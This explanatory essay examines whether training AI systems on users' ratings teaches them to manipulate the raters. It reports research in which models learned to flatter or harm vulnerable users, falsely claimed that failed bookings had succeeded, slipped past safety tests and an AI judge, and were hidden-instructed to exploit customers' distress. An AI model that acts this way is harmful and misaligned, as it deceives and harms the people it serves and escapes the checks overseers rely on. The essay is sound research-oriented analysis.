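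GPT-4o is a harder case for those who defend the requester's feedback as the best reward signal. A thumbs-up is a crude measure, but people in the trial had used the model and still seemed to like it. OpenAI's trials can include thumbs ratings, side-by-side comparisons and usage patterns, though the company didn't say which of these had looked good. Some users might have changed their minds after a month of bad advice, as the shoppers in the experiment by Liang and colleagues did once they learned what they had bought, but others might have kept enjoying the flattery.

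Considered verdicts would avoid the problems specific to emoji reactions, but a reward model could still learn the verdicts imperfectly, as the experiments with a perfect simulated rater showed. Such verdicts would also be scarce. If only one message in a thousand gets a heart, which takes a second to give, far fewer people will write a careful review months later, and those who do may be unusually pleased or angry.

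A fair test would collect hearts from users during the conversation and ask the same users a week later whether the answer had helped. Developers could train one model on each signal, stop both at the same distance from the starting model, and ask a new group of users to judge the answers a week after receiving them. If the model trained on the later judgments still learned to flatter, the cause would be something more basic than the choice of feedback signal.

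## Can a trained system influence the people who rate it?

If the owner misses that the plan counts Easter twice, she would find the mistake with a free afternoon to check it. But suppose the agent spends February persuading her that serious garden shops sell only benches, then delivers a plan for benches, which is much easier to write than a plan for a full range. She can read that plan carefully and still be pleased with it, because her standard has changed. This is manipulation, in which a system earns a better rating by changing the rater's beliefs or wishes instead of doing the task better.

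An agent can change the requester's mind without manipulating her. If it tells her that the factory needs six weeks in summer, she will rate a plan that orders early more highly, and telling her was part of the job. False beliefs are also easier to deal with than altered wishes, because a supplier can confirm whether an order went through but not whether she ought to want a shop full of benches.

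### Why the requester is easier to reach

An annotator usually sees a finished piece of work for a stranger's shop. The shop's owner may talk to the agent for weeks before she rates anything, and every message she reads could affect her rating. She also tells the agent about herself, whereas a policy generally has no information about the annotator who will score it, as Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. The policy can therefore learn only the tricks that work on annotators on average, unless the annotator chats with the model while rating it.

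Suppose flattery raises the ratings of 2 users in 100 by three points and lowers everyone else's by one. Flattering everybody lowers the average rating by 0.92 points, so training removes the flattery. But a policy that can identify those two users and flatter only them raises the average by 0.06 points, so training can strengthen the flattery even though the other 98 users never see it.

An annotator who develops a taste for benches should still judge the plan by the owner's request. But if the owner herself develops that taste, the request seems to have changed, because she has the authority to decide what her shop sells.

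### Armstrong's example

Stuart Armstrong's forum post *Heroin model* describes an extreme case. An AI system can force heroin on a person or leave him alone. As in an assistance game, it tries to satisfy his preferences, which it infers from his behaviour. He will desperately seek more heroin if the system forces it on him, and will mildly avoid it otherwise.

At first the system assigns a fairly high probability to people disliking heroin, so it doesn't force the drug on him. Then it learns exactly how people behave when heroin has been forced on them and when it hasn't. The system assumes that people act rationally, and the only preference in the model that fits their behavior is to strongly want heroin if the system has forced it on them and mildly want to avoid it otherwise. *Heroin model* assigns a value of 2 to satisfying the strong wish and 1 to satisfying the mild one, so the system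 forces the drug on him.

The system treats his preference as a fixed fact it has discovered, yet it behaves just like a system that changes people to make them easier to satisfy. Better predictions of his behaviour made its choice worse, and the theorem implies that more observation can't correct the mistake.

A commenter objected that the injected man's behaviour doesn't support the comparison between 2 and 1, because he would seek the drug just as desperately if everything in his life after the injection were worth 1,000 points less. The commenter suggested checking whether people try to bring about the event or prevent it, and giving the system no reason to interfere if they do neither. Armstrong agreed that the two situations need a common scale, but said he had meant the strength of the craving to indicate the size of the reward.

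The objection is good against a system that infers preferences from behaviour, but weaker against one that trains on ratings, because a rating scale supplies the comparison. If the owner would rate a full-range plan 6 today and a bench plan 9 after the agent has persuaded her, training treats the bench plan as the better result.

Rewarding the system for asking first doesn't necessarily solve the problem. A comment on a related post, *Why we want unbiased learning processes*, imagines designers who make asking worth two points more than acting without permission, whatever the person turns out to want:

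| What the system does | What it learns | Value of giving the drug unasked | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the drug | he approves | 5 | 7 |
| Asks him | he refuses | −1 | 1 |

Asking is worth more in both rows, but the system's own action determines which row applies, so it gets 5 for giving him the drug and 1 for asking. If it maximises the value it expects to end up with, it won't ask. The post calls a learning process biased if the agent's choice of actions can change what it should expect to learn.

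The commenter proposed that the system choose each action by its current estimate of his wishes and update the estimate only afterwards, roughly as Christiano and colleagues did in the backflip work. The reply was that the current estimate also depends on what the system has already done. Developers who retrain on fresh ratings face the same problem, because some of those ratings come from people the previous version has influenced.

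### When the reward function can move

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put this into a general model. An ordinary reward function gives an action the same score whoever the person has become. In their model the score also depends on θ, the person's state of mind, which includes her beliefs, emotions and preferences, and the system's actions can change θ. A system that collects ratings as it goes maximises

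$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

where *H* is the number of steps, *s* is the situation, *a* is the action, and θ has the value it happens to have at step *t*.

Their example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he came to believe them. He scores the first one the system shows him at −100, but it makes him a believer, so he scores each later one at 100. If leaving him alone scores 0, showing him conspiracy theories scores a total of −100 over one step, 0 over two and 100 over three. Any system that plans three or more steps ahead will therefore convert him.

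Carroll and colleagues prove a version of this for a fairly broad class of cases in which a person has two possible states of mind. If the system can earn a higher average reward in the long run after changing the person than it ever could without changing her, a long enough planning horizon makes the change worthwhile. Shorter horizons don't reliably prevent influence, because some influence raises reward immediately. Clickbait, for example, gets a click now but loses the reader's trust later, so a system with a short horizon would choose it, while one with a longer horizon might not.

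Good and bad influence can look identical in the model. If the agent taught the owner to read a cash-flow forecast, she too might come to value plans she once disliked, and the equations could be the same as Bob's. Carroll and colleagues show that a different story about the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable, so someone has to decide which version of the person should do the scoring.

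### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested whether ordinary training on users' ratings would teach a model to manipulate. They started with a small, safety-trained Llama model. Other language models played the users and gave the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round of conversations, the researchers used KTO to train the model toward the best-rated conversations and away from the worst-rated, then repeated the process with the new model.

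In the first of four settings, users talked about a personal problem, such as a temptation to use drugs. In the second, they asked the model to book something, but the booking tool failed and they couldn't see the failure. In the third, they asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, and in the fourth, they asked political questions.

When every simulated user gave feedback that the model could exploit, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model encouraged self-destructive wishes, left out the drawbacks of harmful choices and agreed with political views, however extreme. It also claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. Gemma models with up to 27 billion parameters developed similar problems.

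The researchers then made only some of the users in the personal-problem setting exploitable. The model received background on each user that hinted whether they were easily led or made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and give everyone else appropriate advice. It also did this in a version where the background didn't say that the exploitable users were gullible.

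Standard tests mostly did not detect the change. Scores for sycophancy and toxicity often stayed about the same after training, and in the 2% case they matched the original model's. We would expect this from the flattery example, since a model will show only its good behaviour on a test that contains none of the cues for a vulnerable user.

Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies:

- **Continued safety training.** They mixed standard safety data into every round. In the personal-problem setting this reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, even when safety data made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those would have thought the problem was smaller than it was.
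- **Vetoes by an AI judge.** GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and removed those it considered harmful before training. This often helped, but none of the versions they tried was clearly the best. In the personal-problem and political settings, the judge recognised most of the harmful conversations, and the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline ones that passed. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of making them, which the judge found harder to recognise.

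Reading the model's reasoning might not have helped a developer much either. When the researchers gave a trained model a private space to write its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified the harmful reply as being for the user's own good. It is unclear how closely this reasoning matched whatever produced the reply.

### What the simulation leaves open

The researchers decided in advance what their simulated users would approve of, so the experiment shows what training can do if such users exist, but not how common they are or how clearly real people reveal that they are easy to influence. Williams and colleagues say it was unrealistic that users who took the harmful advice always had a good experience. They also found no significant increase in harm when they trained over conversations of up to ten turns, apparently because the training became unstable. Testing this on real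 users would be costly and could harm them.

A later experiment in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) complicates the result. The researchers adapted three of the settings, leaving out the bookings, and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users were exploitable, and they measured how much more harmfully each model behaved toward those users than toward the rest.

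Larger models exploited users less in the personal-problem setting (the rank correlation between size and exploitation was −0.84), but more in the settings on advice about harmful choices (0.81) and politics (0.72). Eshuijs and colleagues trace the reversal to details of the settings, such as whether the model played a therapist and whether it had to infer from users' wording what they wanted to hear. So a developer can't assume that a larger model will be safer, or that a good test result in one kind of conversation will hold in another.

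The training method may also matter. Williams and colleagues kept the 10 best and 10 worst of every 160 conversations, so a rare harmful reply could have a large effect if a user rated it highly. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same message, a method that mostly reinforces what the model already tends to say. They argue that this preserves some of the original safety training. Their runs were short, with 600 training examples each, and their users were simulated too.

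Most safety benchmarks did not predict which models would exploit users. The exception was a sycophancy benchmark in the setting about harmful choices, where models that were less sycophantic before training exploited users less.

Published accounts of training on real users' reactions report milder problems. In Meta's experiment with heart reactions, the clearest flaw Han and colleagues describe was that the chatbot kept saying goodbye. This is somewhat reassuring, but behaviour aimed at a few people might not show up in averages over a million prompts.

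People can be influenced by AI agents. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people discussed hypothetical choices with an AI agent that was either neutral or secretly instructed to steer them toward a harmful option. In emotional dilemmas, people shifted to a harmful option in about 42% of cases with the manipulative agents and 13% with the neutral one. In financial choices, they did so in about 60% of cases with the manipulative agents and either 28% or 36% with the neutral one (the paper gives both figures). An agent equipped with established psychological tactics was about as effective as one given only the hidden goal.

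Between 76% and 87% of participants, depending on the agent and the type of choice, still called the manipulative agents helpful. The neutral agent scored somewhat higher, at 87% for emotional choices and 98% for financial ones, so training on these ratings would have slightly favoured it. The trial shows that people can be steered without objecting much, but the researchers had set the agents' goal, and the steering did not earn better ratings. The trial is therefore only indirect evidence about what a system would learn from training on ratings.

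### Disempowerment in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of real use, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. It looked for situations that could lead users to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. The study calls this disempowerment potential because transcripts rarely show what users believed or did afterwards.

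A small Claude model first discarded conversations with no real relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each of the three kinds. For example, agreeing with a delusion counted as severe potential for false beliefs. On a test set, more than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale. The first model kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations.

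Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for false beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of some kind occurred in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. There were also signs that users had actually adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and that users had acted against their own values in 0.018%. These last two figures are probably underestimates, since people who regret following advice may never come back to say so.

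Sharma and colleagues examined how users rated such conversations in a separate sample of more than 500,000 that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Conversations in which users had acted against their values, often by sending a message the assistant had written and then regretting it, had a below-average share, presumably because these users had noticed the harm.

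This doesn't show that users would have preferred a worse answer to a better one. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different reply. Users and Claude also influenced each other. In the conversations about false beliefs, the most common pattern was that a user asked for validation, received it and built on it. The study doesn't establish that Claude created the wish for validation, or that training on ratings taught it to agree.

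Sharma and colleagues suggest that the ratings may instead reflect "a robust human desire to defer", which they don't regard as harmful in itself. An owner who lets the agent choose her stock because she would rather spend February with her family hasn't necessarily lost anything she values. If so, her thumbs-up accurately shows what she wanted. Asking the same users months later whether they were glad they had deferred would help distinguish the two explanations.

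The researchers also tested whether a reward model would favour disempowering answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite such answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to pick the best answer from increasingly large sets. The share of disempowering answers among those picked did not change substantially as the sets grew.

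The reward model therefore favoured disempowering answers less than the thumbs data might suggest, but it didn't discourage them either. The AI model that classified the answers was inconsistent, which may have hidden a small effect. Choosing among 32 answers is also weaker optimisation than reinforcement learning.

### Ratings from outside the conversation

The most direct protection is to have someone other than the owner do the rating. The agent can't target the vulnerabilities of an annotator it has never met, and it hasn't spent February persuading her to prefer benches. But she lacks the owner's knowledge of the shop. If the owner writes that she now wants only benches, the annotator may be unable to tell whether the owner thought it over or the agent wore her down.

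Outsiders can also miss the pressure itself. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models the role of a company's assistant, with a hidden instruction to promote an option they wouldn't otherwise recommend. Twelve of them used a customer's distress or money troubles to push it. One advised an airline customer to take a $150 voucher instead of a $420 refund, citing her tight finances.

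Jiang and colleagues then tested whether AI judges could recognise such replies without seeing the instruction. Judges with no special training averaged at most 62% accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. Detectors trained on examples reached 79%, but did worse on kinds of vulnerability that were absent from their training. The models had been instructed to behave this way and had not learned it from ratings, but an outside rater would face much the same task in either case.

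A developer could keep the owner's rating and use outsiders only to veto manipulative conversations. This preserves more of the owner's knowledge, but it depends on the outsiders recognising subtler manipulation, and the vetoes in the simulated experiment failed in those cases.

### Later ratings

Waiting until September to rate the agent helps if it lied about the parasols and the owner still wants them, just as waiting helped the misled shoppers in the experiment by Liang and colleagues. If the agent has changed what the owner wants, a later rating may make things worse, because she will judge the agent by her changed wishes. Carroll and colleagues argue that scoring everything by a person's final state of mind leaves a system free to influence that person in any way, because their earlier objections no longer count.

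The ratings of Claude conversations fit this distinction. Users who regretted a message gave lower ratings, while users who had adopted a false belief generally didn't. A delayed rating still draws on the owner's private knowledge of the shop, and it adds facts about the summer. But if her standards have changed since she made the request, the rating no longer reflects the judgement she had then.

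### Rewards that ignore changes the system caused

Developers could instead score every plan by the wishes the owner had before the agent influenced her. Suppose she would rate the outcomes as follows:

| Outcome | By her original wishes | By her changed wishes |
|---|---|---|
| Full range, no persuasion | 6 | 4 |
| Benches only, after persuasion | 3 | 9 |
| Her own plan, no agent | 5 | 5 |

If she rates each plan when she receives it, the bench plan scores 9 and the full range scores 6. If both scores use her original wishes, the bench plan scores 3, the full range still scores 6, and the agent gains nothing by persuading her.

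The drawback is that she can't learn what she wants by seeing a plan, which was one of the main reasons for asking her. A reward fixed in February might discard both a wish the agent had planted and one the plan had helped her discover. If she began with a mistaken enthusiasm for benches, the agent would have an incentive to keep her enthusiastic.

Serving a person's original wishes doesn't always rule out influence either. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

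Scoring plans by the wishes the owner would have developed without the agent accounts for changes that come from ordinary learning. But it requires a model of an owner who never met the agent, and it gives no credit for anything worthwhile the agent taught her.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The most cautious allows influence only if every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as having no system. In the table, the full range fails this test because the changed owner rates it 4 and her own plan 5. The bench plan fails because the original owner rates it 3. The only acceptable choice is to have no agent. The test is less restrictive where the versions of her agree. Both would want to know that the factory needs six weeks in summer, so an agent could change her mind about the delivery dates and still pass.
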